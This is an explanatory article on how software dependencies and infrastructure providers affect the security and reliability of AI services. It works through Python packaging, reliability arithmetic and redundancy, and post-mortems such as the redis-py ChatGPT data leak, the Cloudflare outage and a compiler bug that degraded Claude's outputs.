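# Inherited trustworthiness in AI systems: how software dependencies affect security and reliability

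## Dependencies, trust and the limit they set on a system

An AI service such as a chatbot relies on a lot of software that its makers did not write. They use ready-made libraries for mathematics, networking and file handling, and they rent computers and networks from other companies. Any software or outside service that the system needs, either to be built or to run, is a dependency. A dependency may contain mistakes, go offline or come under an attacker's control, and any of these can damage the systems that depend on it.

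Engineers often say that a system is no more trustworthy than its least trustworthy dependency. This is nearly true of a typical Python program because of how Python runs code, but it is false as a general rule. Engineers can build a reliable system from unreliable parts, and a system built from secure parts can still be insecure.

### The layers under an AI service

A company can run its own chat service on a model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are large files of numbers produced by training, and they do nothing until a program called an inference server loads them onto graphics processors. The server also groups requests from many users and computes the replies. One popular inference server is vLLM (2026), an open-source project that began in a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, and now has more than 2,000 contributors.

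vLLM in turn needs PyTorch, a numerical framework, which is a library for multiplying large matrices and similar work. It needs compilers, programs that translate code into instructions for a particular chip; one of them, Numba, translates Python functions while the service is running. It needs NVIDIA's CUDA software to reach the graphics processors. On the side that faces the users it has FastAPI, a web framework, which receives requests over the network and passes them on. The operating system lies under all of this, and under that lie the cloud provider's machines. A company that rents access to somebody else's model skips most of these installations. It then depends on the provider, and through the provider on a similar stack that it cannot inspect.

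The layers also have to be compatible with each other. vLLM's developers compile its prebuilt binaries against particular versions of CUDA and PyTorch, so an operator who changes one layer may have to change the layers next to it too.

### Installing a Python package

Most Python software comes from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public repository to which anyone can upload. A developer installs vLLM by running one command with an installer, usually pip. The installer picks a version of vLLM and reads the list of other packages that version needs. It then does the same for each of those packages, and for the packages they need, until it has a set of versions that satisfies every requirement.

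vLLM's dependency list for version 0.21.0, released in May 2026, has 69 entries. Only 16 fix an exact version, 31 give a range or a minimum, and 22 name no version, in which case pip normally takes the newest release that fits. Two people who run the same install command a week apart can therefore end up with different software.

The 69 are only the direct dependencies. Transitive dependencies are packages installed because another package needs them, and the developer has usually never heard of most of them. *PyPitfall* (2025), a survey of 378,573 packages on PyPI, found an average of 2.6 direct dependencies per package and 129.6 transitive ones, counting a package each time it appeared.

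According to *Secure installs*, a page of pip's documentation, the installer by default doesn't check for remote tampering and runs arbitrary code from packages. A package that comes as source code can run its build script during installation, while pip only unpacks a wheel, the ready-built format, and its code runs when a program imports it. Either way, the code has the full rights of the process that runs it. Python doesn't isolate packages from one another, so any of them can read the process's memory, open its files, send data over the network and collect the access tokens that operators commonly leave in its environment, as malicious releases of the AI gateway LiteLLM did in March 2026. Even tqdm, a small library on vLLM's list that draws progress bars, has the same rights inside the process as the code that handles customers' requests.

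The simplest way for developers to control what they install is pinning, which means fixing the exact version of each dependency. Pinning stops new releases from being installed unnoticed, but it also keeps out security fixes until someone changes the pin. Updating pins is a chore with a fast-moving project such as vLLM, which put out four releases between 27 April and 15 May 2026. According to pip's *Repeatable installs*, a developer who pins only version numbers also still trusts the site that supplies the files and the certificate authorities that vouch for its identity.

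A hash closes that gap. It is a short fingerprint that a function such as SHA-256 computes from a file's bytes. Changing one byte changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. A developer writes the expected hash next to each pinned version, and pip rejects any file that does not match. Once one entry has a hash, pip requires one for every package, including transitive dependencies, because an attacker could otherwise get in through a package without one. Since version 26.2, developers can turn this rule off. The hash must come from the developer; pip does not count one that PyPI sends with the download, because anyone who tampered with the file there could replace the hash too.

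A publisher signs a file digitally by using a private key, which is a secret number, to compute a signature over it. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes. A provenance record is a signed statement of which source code and build process produced the file. Neither a hash nor a signature shows whether the code is good. If a developer pins a malicious release, the hash ensures that every later installation gets that same release, and a thief who has the private key can produce valid signatures.

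In practice, provenance coverage is patchy. The PyPI page for vLLM 0.33.0 lists a SHA-256 hash for each of the release's three files but no provenance. PyPI also notes on the page that it is "a repository for distributing packages, not a service for auditing them".

### Trusted and trustworthy

In computer security, a trusted component is one that somebody relies on, whether or not it deserves that trust. A trustworthy component deserves it for some stated property, such as keeping data secret, giving correct output or staying available.

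*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the dependence of system A on system B as the extent to which B's dependability affects A's. Dependence can range from total, where any failure of B makes A fail, to none. The paper defines trust as accepted dependence, meaning that this level of dependence is judged acceptable. The judgement may be explicit, even part of a contract, or it may be unthinking, or unwilling when A has no alternative to B. The original definition of dependability is the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust, which is close to what "trustworthy" means here.

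The less A's makers have done to tolerate B's failures, therefore, the more they trust B, whatever they might say if asked. By this measure, the operator of an ordinary Python service trusts tqdm a great deal.

Dependencies can cause three kinds of problem, which call for different defences. A bug is a mistake that causes wrong behaviour without anyone intending harm. A vulnerability is an unintended flaw that an attacker can use. A malicious release is a published version of a package to which someone has deliberately added harmful code. Its author needs someone to install it but does not need a flaw in anyone else's software.

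Ordinary bugs deserve more attention than they get. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) summarises a study by Liu and colleagues of 929 bugs from five inference engines, the same kind of program as vLLM. More than 35% of the bugs caused something other than a crash, such as a wrong output or a hang, which an operator may not notice as easily.

Avizienis and colleagues also described how a fault in one component can spread to the components that depend on it. A fault, such as a wrong line of code, can lie dormant for years. When some input activates it, it produces an error, meaning a wrong internal state. If the error reaches the results that the component passes to another, the component has failed, and the receiver treats this failure as a new external fault. This sequence can stop at any step. The faulty line may never run, or a later step may overwrite the wrong value before it is used.

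A system's trusted computing base is the set of all parts whose failure could break a given security property. The Orange Book, the US Department of Defense's evaluation criteria from the 1980s, made the term standard. A small base is better because somebody has to check all of it. For a Python chat service that must keep customers' conversations secret, the base includes the cloud provider's machines, the operating system, the Python interpreter and every package loaded into the process.

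### Reliability when every part has to work

Suppose a system needs all of its n components, and component i works on a given occasion with probability r_i. Let R be the probability that the whole system works. Even without knowing how the failures relate to one another, we can bound R from both sides:

1 − Σ(1 − r_i) ≤ R ≤ min r_i

The upper bound holds because the system works only when every component works, so it can't be more reliable than its least reliable component. The lower bound holds because the system fails only if at least one component fails, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the components' separate chances of failure. If that sum exceeds 1, the bound is zero. If the components fail independently, R equals the product r₁ × r₂ × … × r_n.

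If a service needs all 200 of its components to work, and each fails on one request in a thousand, the service's reliability is at least 1 − 200 × 0.001 = 0.8 and at most 0.999. If the components fail independently, it is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.819, so the service fails on almost one request in five.

R is lowest, at 0.8, when no two components ever fail on the same request, so that every failure affects a different request. It is highest, at 0.999, when all 200 fail together, for example because they share a power supply. Shared causes of failure therefore make a system more reliable if it needs every part, but less reliable if it has spare parts.

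The weakest-link bound is also a poor guide to how often a system fails by accident. If one of the 200 components drops to 0.95 and the rest stay the same, the bound is 0.95, but under independence the system works only 78% of the time. Most of the loss comes from the 199 good components, so repairing the bad one completely would raise the system's reliability only to about 0.82.

All of this assumes that the r_i are known. Showing with 95% confidence that a component reaches 0.999 takes about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure, which is manageable. Showing that it fails less than once in a billion hours would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical testing cannot establish reliability at the level that life-critical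 systems need. They also concluded that testing cannot establish, at that level, whether separately written programs fail independently.

An attacker invalidates the calculation in another way, by choosing the inputs. Each r_i describes how often a component fails on the inputs it happens to receive. One program in a 1980s experiment had a fault that made it fail 607 times in a million random tests, a reliability of 0.9994. Anyone who knew the fault could have sent only inputs that trigger it, and the reliability would have been zero. Attackers also choose where and when to strike. They can try one component after another, or use a single stolen token to tamper with several packages on the same day, so failures that would be unrelated under normal use happen together.

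Against such an opponent, the effort an attack requires is a better guide than its probability. If breaking component i takes an attacker effort c_i, and any one break is enough, then breaking the system takes the smallest c_i, so in this case the system is only as secure as its weakest link. Each new dependency can lower that minimum but never raise it.

### The weakest-dependency argument

Laid out in steps, the argument that a system is no more trustworthy than its least trustworthy dependency runs like this:

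1. The system uses a certain dependency in delivering some property, such as secrecy.
2. Whenever the dependency fails at its part, the system fails to deliver the property.
3. The dependency deserves reliance for its part only to degree t.
4. So the system deserves reliance for that property to degree t at most.

The same reasoning applies to each dependency, so the lowest t sets the limit. The argument is valid, but it relies on step 2, the claim that the system never works when the dependency has failed. If that is true, the system cannot work more often than the dependency does. Avizienis and colleagues call the relationship in step 2 total dependence. People tend to accept step 2 on the basis of step 1 alone, although step 1 is a much weaker claim.

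Whether step 2 holds depends on the property and the kind of fault. A bug in a progress-bar library such as tqdm will rarely change what a model answers, so step 2 is false of tqdm if the concern is honest mistakes that make the output incorrect. It is true of tqdm, and of nearly every other package in the process, if the concern is a malicious release that leaks secrets, because each package has the full rights of the process. The "least trustworthy" dependency therefore has to be the least trustworthy for the property being assessed, since a cloud provider with frequent outages may still keep secrets well.

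Engineers have three ways of making step 2 false on purpose.

#### Redundancy

Put three copies of a component side by side, each correct with probability 0.99, and let a perfect voter pass on the majority's answer. If the copies fail independently, the vote is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 = 0.9997

The whole system is more reliable than any one of the three copies. The voter is a new dependency that must work every time, but with a voter reliability of 0.999, the system's reliability is still 0.9987.

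The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the three copies fail independently. If only a tenth of each copy's failures come from a cause that affects all three, reliability drops from 0.9997 to about 0.9988, and the vote fails about four times as often as predicted. This matters a great deal for software, because identical copies of a program have identical bugs. N-version programming is meant to address this problem by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a vote among the versions.

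Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and the researchers ran each version on a million random inputs. The versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 if failures were independent, and eight failed together on two inputs. Versions from different universities also failed together. Some of the shared faults came from ordinary gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry. Three points lie on a line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these angles.

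Advocates of N-version programming objected to the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their original paper had claimed less than some readers thought. It rejected the assumption that versions fail independently, but only for the one problem it tested, and it said that a voting system may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that voting is useless.

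Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. They used the original specification, varied the agent, the model and the programming language, and accepted 48 of the resulting programs. More than one program failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting still reduced failures from an average of 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three, a worthwhile improvement when an extra version costs so little. If the failures had been independent, the average group of three would have failed less than once in the million inputs at the same individual failure rates.

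Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used twelve models and 224 programming problems to measure how far voting among programs falls short of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. Votes among three programs achieved 0.43 of that gain, and less than 0.3 when one model had written all three. An operator who wants redundancy should therefore choose programs with different origins. The same applies to dependencies in general, since two packages that both need a third will both be affected when it breaks.

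Redundancy makes data harder to keep secret. Three copies that each hold the customer's data give an attacker three places to steal it from. If each copy independently stays secure with probability 0.99, the probability that all three do is about 0.97.

#### End-to-end checks

A second way is to let a dependency fail and catch the failure at the end. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) give the classic account in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, using the example of a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. The disks may misread, the software may garble a block, the network may lose a packet, and either computer may crash. The program checks the finished copy instead of making every step reliable. Computer B reads the copy back from its disk, computes a checksum and sends it to A, which compares it with the checksum of the original. If the two differ, the program starts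 again. Users therefore don't have to trust the network, or most of the other components, to deliver the file undamaged.

Saltzer and colleagues also describe a case at M.I.T. in which programmers left out the final check. They assumed transmission was reliable because the network verified a checksum on every hop between gateways. But nothing protected the data inside a gateway. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and over time it damaged source files of an operating system. The owners had to repair the files by comparing them by hand with old printed listings.

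The hashes in a Python requirements file provide an end-to-end check that the file arriving on the server is the one the developer originally chose. The developer therefore no longer needs to trust PyPI or the network in between to deliver it unaltered.

Such a check needs a right answer to compare against or an easy way to recognise one. A program can verify the solution of an equation by substituting it back, even if the library that found it is unreliable. No comparable test exists for most of what a language model writes. Retrying helps only if the failure is temporary. If the dependency fails too often, the service spends its time starting over, so the lower layers still need to be reasonably reliable. Checking results does not protect secrets, because a component that has leaked a customer's data can still return a correct result.

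#### Isolation with few privileges

The remaining way is to limit what a failed component can do. Under the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, every program should run with only the rights its job requires. For example, an operator can run the code that decodes user-uploaded images in a separate process with no network access, no access tokens and no files except the image. A malicious release of the decoder could still return the wrong picture, but it would have no tokens to steal and no direct way to send anything out.

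Isolation mainly protects secrecy and the rest of the system; it does nothing to make the decoder's own output correct. It also requires trust in the operating system or whatever else enforces the boundary. This is usually a good trade, because an operator can replace a hundred packages in the trusted computing base with one well-studied mechanism. Isolation works badly when a component needs access to what is being protected. An AI gateway, for example, must hold the keys to the model providers and reach the network, so a sandbox cannot remove those rights without stopping the service.

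### Sound parts in an unsound whole

Strong dependencies do not guarantee a strong system, although weak ones do not always make a system weak. In the upper half of the reliability calculation, 200 good components produced a mediocre service. The problem is worse for security, because a combination of components can fail even when no single component does.

Two services that are each secure on their own can leak a secret when connected. Suppose service A holds a secret bit, which is 0 or 1. It receives a random bit over a private line and publishes a 0 if the two bits are equal and a 1 if they differ. An outsider who sees only this output learns nothing about the secret, because 0 and 1 are equally likely whatever the secret is. Service B generates random bits, sends them over a private line and also publishes them. It has no secrets to leak. But if B's private line is connected to A's, an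 outsider can work out the secret by comparing the bits that A and B publish. Both services still behave as before. A was secure only while nobody else knew the random bit, and A had no control over that.

In the 1980s security theorists found that two systems can each meet some formal definitions of secrecy while their combination does not. One such definition was nondeducibility, which roughly requires that nothing an outsider sees should rule out any possible secret activity. *A Unifying Approach to the Security of Distributed and Multi-Threaded Programs* recounts that this observation led Daryl McCullough to look for a property that still holds when systems are combined. McCullough took up the question in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). Noninterference requires that what users with secrets do should have no effect on what other users see.

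McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, showed that systems with a stricter property than noninterference, called restrictiveness, form a secure and restrictive system when connected. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, later proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition if there is no feedback, meaning that no component's output returns to it through other components. They also gave a method of connecting systems that preserves noninterference when there is feedback. An AI agent that calls a tool, reads the result and calls the tool again forms this kind of feedback loop.

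Most software has no proof that its security properties survive being combined with other software, and developers find out by trial which combinations work. vLLM's list of dependencies excludes every release of the transformers library from 5.0 to 5.4, as well as 5.5.0, but accepts older and newer ones. A reviewer who examined one of the excluded releases by itself might well have found nothing wrong with it. Approving packages one at a time doesn't establish that they are safe together. For secrecy, it is enough only if the property reviewed still holds when the packages are combined.

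## Failures that reached ChatGPT from a library and a network provider

Two failures of ChatGPT began in dependencies and involved no attacker. In March 2023, a bug in a database library let some users see other people's data. In November 2025, a faulty file at Cloudflare, a company whose network carries traffic for many websites, cut users off from ChatGPT and other AI services. Cloudflare and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both published accounts detailed enough to work out where each failure could have been stopped.

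### How one user's data reached another

OpenAI kept copies of user information in Redis, a program that holds data in memory, so that ChatGPT's server didn't have to query the main database for every request. The server ran on Python and reached Redis through an open-source library called redis-py, which keeps a pool of open connections. A task takes a connection from the pool, sends a request, reads the reply and returns the connection for another task to use. Replies arrive in the same order as the requests, and only this order links a reply to its request.

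A cancelled request could upset the order, according to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*. Suppose Ana and Ben are both using ChatGPT:

1. A task working for Ana sends a request for Ana's record.
2. The server cancels the task after the request has gone out but before the task has read the reply.
3. The connection goes back to the pool with Ana's reply still unread.
4. A task working for Ben takes the same connection and requests Ben's record. It reads the first reply on the connection, which is Ana's.

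Ben's reply is now unread, so the connection stays one reply behind until something closes it. In *Off by 1*, a developer with the username drago-balto showed this with a short script. It stored the word "foo" under the name foo and "bar" under the name bar, then cancelled a request for foo. The next request, for bar, returned "foo". The script then sent a test message, which should have returned "PONG" but failed. A new request for foo returned "PONG" instead.

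The stray reply usually had the wrong data type for the task that read it, so the server reported an error and the user had to try again. But sometimes the type matched, and the server treated Ana's record as Ben's.

The library already contained the flaw when OpenAI changed its own server at 1 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 20 March, unintentionally causing a spike in cancelled Redis requests. Between then and 10 a.m., the bug may have exposed payment-related data of 1.2% of active ChatGPT Plus subscribers. The data included names, email and payment addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of credit cards, but not full card numbers. Some users also saw titles from another person's chat history, and possibly the first message of a new conversation.

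OpenAI believed that very few people's payment data had reached someone else. For that to happen, a subscriber had to open a confirmation email sent during those hours or visit the "Manage my subscription" page. OpenAI had not confirmed any earlier leaks but could not rule them out. It took ChatGPT offline to deal with the problem, so the bug affected the service's availability as well as users' privacy.

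### A repair that took several releases

Developers knew about the bug before the leak, but mainly as a cause of errors. In *BaseException at I/O corrupts Connection*, a GitHub discussion among redis-py contributors that began in December 2022, one participant pointed out that the problem had come back twice, in versions 3.0 and 4.2.

An engineer's blog, selfboot.cn (2023), traces the bug's latest return to a 2022 change in how redis-py handled errors. Python reports errors and interruptions as exceptions, which it groups into classes. After the change, redis-py closed a connection only for exceptions in the ordinary class. Python has put cancellations outside that class since version 3.8, so cancelling a request no longer closed its connection.

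The contributors disagreed about which part of a program should clean up after an interruption. The contributor who made the change argued for leaving the choice to the code using the connection, because some interruptions are harmless. Others replied that this code cannot detect that a reply is still unread. No cleanup happened while the question remained unsettled. GitHub's *Revert #2104, provide way to disable disconnects in read_response()* (2023), a proposal to reverse the change, dates from 5 January, more than two months before the leak.

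An engineer in the bike and scooter business of Lyft, a transport company, had also encountered the bug. It took perhaps a day to put one server into a bad state, and colleagues usually just shut that server down. The engineer eventually investigated, pinned an older version of redis-py and added a test to stop anyone from upgrading it without thinking. This protected Lyft's service, but the engineer later wrote that the company had not even held a post-mortem.

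drago-balto reported the bug on 17 March 2023, three days before the leak, and suggested closing the connection whenever a request is cancelled. The maintainers first tried something else. Version 4.5.3 kept the task going until it had read the reply, even after a cancellation, but did so only for commands sent in batches. The accompanying test missed the gap. As selfboot.cn explains, it waited a full second before cancelling, and by then the request had finished.

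A second report, drago-balto's *Canceling async Redis command leaves connection open*, supplied a better test. The test placed a small relay between the library and Redis that delayed data by a tenth of a second in each direction, which left enough time to cancel a command at the wrong moment. Version 4.5.4 extended the protection to all commands and passed the test. One contributor then showed that a task that can't really be cancelled may lock up the program. Version 4.5.5 closed the connection, as drago-balto had originally proposed.

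People who relied on security notices would have had trouble following these events. The public CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities had no entry for the bug until 26 March, six days after the leak. *CVE-2023-28858* (2023), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, attributes the entry to reports about ChatGPT and rates the severity at only 3.7 out of 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-28859* (2023), which covers what the first repair missed, rates it at 6.5. Redis' *Releases* includes a security warning for version 4.5.4 but lists the lasting repair, in 4.5.5, among the ordinary bug fixes.

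A script by drago-balto triggered the bug with the library's ordinary client, although OpenAI wrote that the bug appeared only in the client for Redis Cluster, which spreads data over several machines.

### What a check on the user's identity would have done

Step 2 of the weakest-dependency argument is that the system fails whenever the dependency does. Let q be the share of requests on which the dependency fails, and f the share of those failures that also make the system fail. The dependency then makes the system fail on a share q × f of all requests. Step 2 means that f = 1.

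For secrecy, f was well below 1 in the ChatGPT case, since most stray replies caused only an error message. For availability, f was close to 1, because a user who got either an error or somebody else's page had not received the right page. OpenAI's server change raised q, and the number of leaks rose with it. How far redis-py deserved to be relied on, the t of step 3, therefore depended on how often the program around it cancelled requests, and was not a fixed property of the library. A developer who had pinned redis-py and tested it thoroughly under the previous month's traffic could still have had this leak.

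OpenAI could have made f almost zero for secrecy by checking who owned each record. If each record in Redis contains its owner's user number, the server can compare it with the number of the user it is serving. If they differ, the server can discard the record, close the connection and read the main database instead. OpenAI added a check of this kind after the leak. Such a check would have turned most of the wrong records on 20 March into slow replies or error messages.

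Checks on results do not usually protect secrets, but this one does, because the leak consisted of returning a wrong result. The check would not detect a mix-up between two records of the same user, but that error would not expose either record to anyone else.

### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Many websites place Cloudflare's network between their visitors and their own servers. A visitor's request goes first to a Cloudflare proxy, a program that filters requests and passes them on. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) reports that about 20% of the world's websites use the network.

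One part of the proxy, Bot Management, scores how likely each request is to come from a program instead of a person. It needs a file listing the features, or traits of a request, that its machine-learning model uses. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every few minutes and sends it to every machine in its network so it can respond quickly to new kinds of bots.

Cloudflare (2025) reported that at 11:05 UTC its engineers changed the permissions on a database so that users could see the details of more tables. The query that built the feature file listed a table's columns without specifying a database, so after the change it also returned duplicates from a second database. The model normally used about 60 features, and the proxy had reserved memory for up to 200, but the duplicates took the file over that limit. The proxy's code detected this and raised an error, but nothing handled the error, so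 the proxy crashed and visitors got an error page.

ChatGPT and Sora, OpenAI's video service, were among the services that went down, and SiliconANGLE reported problems with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Measurements by ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring company, showed that requests were still reaching Cloudflare but returning server errors, so the fault was in processing the requests, not in the network connections.

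The engineers took a while to find the cause. Only some of the database machines had the new permissions at first, so every five minutes the system could produce either a good file or a bad one. The whole network kept recovering and failing, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's machines, happened to go down at the same time, and this made an attack seem more likely. At 14:24 the engineers stopped the system from producing new files, and by 14:30 they had restored an older file and most traffic was flowing. The last services recovered at 17:06.

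Step 2 held almost completely for customers on the newest version of the proxy. If the proxy returned an error, the request failed even if the AI company's own servers were working. But Cloudflare was still moving customers from an older version, which kept passing traffic when it received the same bad file but gave every request a score of zero. Sites that blocked requests with low scores turned away real visitors, while sites that did not use the scores were unaffected.

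So a Cloudflare proxy could keep working when its bot detector failed. The new version could have rejected the oversized file and kept using the previous one, as engineers eventually arranged by hand after three hours. It could also have let requests through without a bot score. That would have admitted some bots, but most sites would probably prefer extra bots to having no visitors for a few hours.

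Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from outside the company, and to add more switches for turning features off across the network. It later built a tool called Snapstone, which it says releases new configurations gradually, monitors for errors, and restores the old configuration if something goes wrong. Other kinds of changes continued to cause problems. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) reports that a change to the management of internet addresses made some customers' services unreachable that day.

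Google's Gemini chatbot had a comparable failure on 10 June 2026, caused by one of Google's own databases. The database, which kept records about deployed tools, became overloaded because too many requests went to a few of its parts. Gemini was unavailable or returned many errors for about seven hours, and full recovery took almost 15 hours, according to CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026).

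OpenAI and Anthropic could not repair Cloudflare's proxy, but Cloudflare's customers can prepare another route, either through a second network company or directly to their own servers. The direct route lacks Cloudflare's protection against floods of hostile traffic, so it suits a short emergency better than normal use.

The other route also has to work when Cloudflare is down. During the outage, most customers couldn't log in to Cloudflare's control panel because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots. An operator whose emergency plan began with changing a setting there would have been stuck. Cloudflare's engineers were able to route Workers KV, a storage service, around the failing proxy at about 13:05, and errors fell in the Cloudflare products that relied on Workers KV well before the main repair.

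### Three AI services down on one morning

On 3 September 2026, Claude, ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's chatbot Grok all had outages within about two hours. Walker (2026) noted that morning, in *Widespread AI outage underway*, that outages are common but it is unusual for all three to be down at once. The times and causes below come from the companies, as reported in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*.

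| Service | Main problems, Pacific time | Cause given by the company |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 to 9:16 a.m. | An unspecified infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 to about 10 a.m. | An outage at a data centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT | 7:43 to 8:17 a.m., with more errors later | A routing error |

SpaceXAI apologised both to Grok's users and to its "compute partners", the companies that rent its machines. Anthropic is one of these companies, and ITPro reported that it had agreed to rent all the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre. The timing and the lease make a connection between the Grok and Claude outages likely, but Anthropic has not confirmed one. The companies' status pages show Claude's errors starting seven minutes before Grok's, but this is weak evidence either way because such pages record when somebody noticed a problem.

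The evidence for a link with ChatGPT is weaker. Its problems began more than an hour later, and OpenAI gave a cause of its own. Some people suggested that users who could not reach Claude or Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. That can happen when many customers have the same fallback, but nobody has shown that it happened here. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud outages that day, and Cloudflare told ITPro that its network was working normally.

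Losing one data centre was enough to take Grok down for more than three hours, so step 2 held in that case. If Claude's errors did come from Memphis, step 2 held only in part. Anthropic, which also rents machines from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, reported higher error rates for several models, not a complete shutdown.

### When the spare provider fails too

Developers can protect an application against such outages by sending requests to a second model provider when the first fails. If each provider is unavailable 1% of the time and their outages are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. But if a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a cause they share, both are down for more than nine hours a year. Almost all of that time comes from the shared cause, so adding a third provider with the same weakness would barely reduce it.

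Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from several companies, also had problems on 3 September. International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* says that Cursor blamed its problems on failures of Grok and Claude. A choice of models provides a backup only if the application switches automatically and the substitute does the job well enough. Developers can only know whether it does if they have tested their prompts on both models.

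AI companies are likely to share causes of failure because they rent from a small group of suppliers that also depend on one another. In June 2025, a failure at Google Cloud took down some of Cloudflare's services, which ThousandEyes used as an example of an outage that starts with a supplier's supplier. VentureBeat listed ChatGPT and Claude among the services that had problems that day. A company that used Google for computing and Cloudflare for its network could have had problems with both because of the same failure.

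Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Both companies also supply Anthropic with computing power, own part of it and compete with it. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI run into 2029 and commit it to spending up to $120.5 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. An application that uses Claude and keeps Grok as a backup could therefore lose both if a SpaceXAI data centre fails.

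Disruptions have also become more frequent. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) reports that AI platforms had 51 days of high disruption in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 6 a year earlier. These figures come from outage reports that users submit to Downdetector, and users often can't tell whether the AI service or a supplier behind it has failed.

Switching to other machines is harder for AI companies than for ordinary websites. A website that loses one data centre can usually move to general-purpose servers elsewhere. Large models need specialised processors that are expensive and in short supply, as ThousandEyes pointed out in a report quoted by CRN. Spare capacity may not exist when an AI company needs it, so the company has to reserve it in advance and pay for it while it stands idle. Application operators also need to know where a backup provider's models run, but outsiders often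 cannot find out. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that without a clear account of the September failures, customers could not judge how far their providers depended on the same suppliers.

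## Silent errors from a compiler and an AI gateway

Some faults in dependencies make answers worse or more expensive without causing any requests to fail. These faults are harder to notice than outages because nothing unusual appears in the error logs, so they can last for days or weeks.

### How Claude lost its most likely word

Three bugs made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Two were mistakes in the company's own setup. From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third bug was in XLA, a dependency that compiles code for Google's AI chips,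 called TPUs.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software around it draws one at random according to these probabilities. To avoid nonsense, Claude's software draws only from the most probable tokens, typically those that together make up 99% or 99.9% of the total probability. Finding the k most probable tokens is called top-k selection.

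Each Claude model is spread over tens of chips or more, so sorting all the probabilities exactly takes time. Anthropic therefore used an approximate top-k operation, which is faster but may miss some of the least likely candidates, which should hardly matter because the software rarely picks them. But for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together), the operation returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.97 after "The capital of France is" and the operation drops "Paris", the software has to choose among tokens that shared the other 0.03.

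Anthropic had seen a similar symptom in December 2024, when the most probable token sometimes vanished at temperature zero. Temperature controls randomness, and at zero the software should always choose the most probable token. The engineers added a workaround for this case and later traced the problem to mixed numerical precision. Claude's models compute token probabilities as 16-bit numbers, which hold only two or three significant digits. The TPU's vector processor is built for 32-bit numbers, so the compiler converts some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. Two steps of a calculation can then use different values for the same probability.

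A simplified example shows how a token can disappear. Suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.4010, which the 16-bit format rounds to 0.4004. One step finds the highest probability in 32 bits, which is 0.4010. The next step searches for a token whose 16-bit probability is at least 0.4010 and finds none.

In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th), Anthropic deployed new code that fixed this mismatch. The engineers also removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed, but it had been hiding the fault in the approximate top-k operation too. In the terms of Avizienis and colleagues, the compiler's fault was dormant until a correct repair elsewhere activated it.

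The bug was hard to diagnose because its effects changed with the operations that ran before and after it, and with whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed that it affected the Haiku 3.5 model and thought it might have affected Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests, but did not publish the share of requests affected. It reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It then switched to exact top-k selection, which had become much less computationally demanding since Anthropic chose the approximation.

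### Why Anthropic's tests missed the bug

Before a release, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, and tries the new version on a small group of users. These checks missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A model that writes one odd word can still reach the right answer, which the benchmark then counts as correct. This recovery lowers f for benchmark accuracy, where f is the share of the dependency's failures that make the system fail. It also hides the fault from anyone who looks only at the score.

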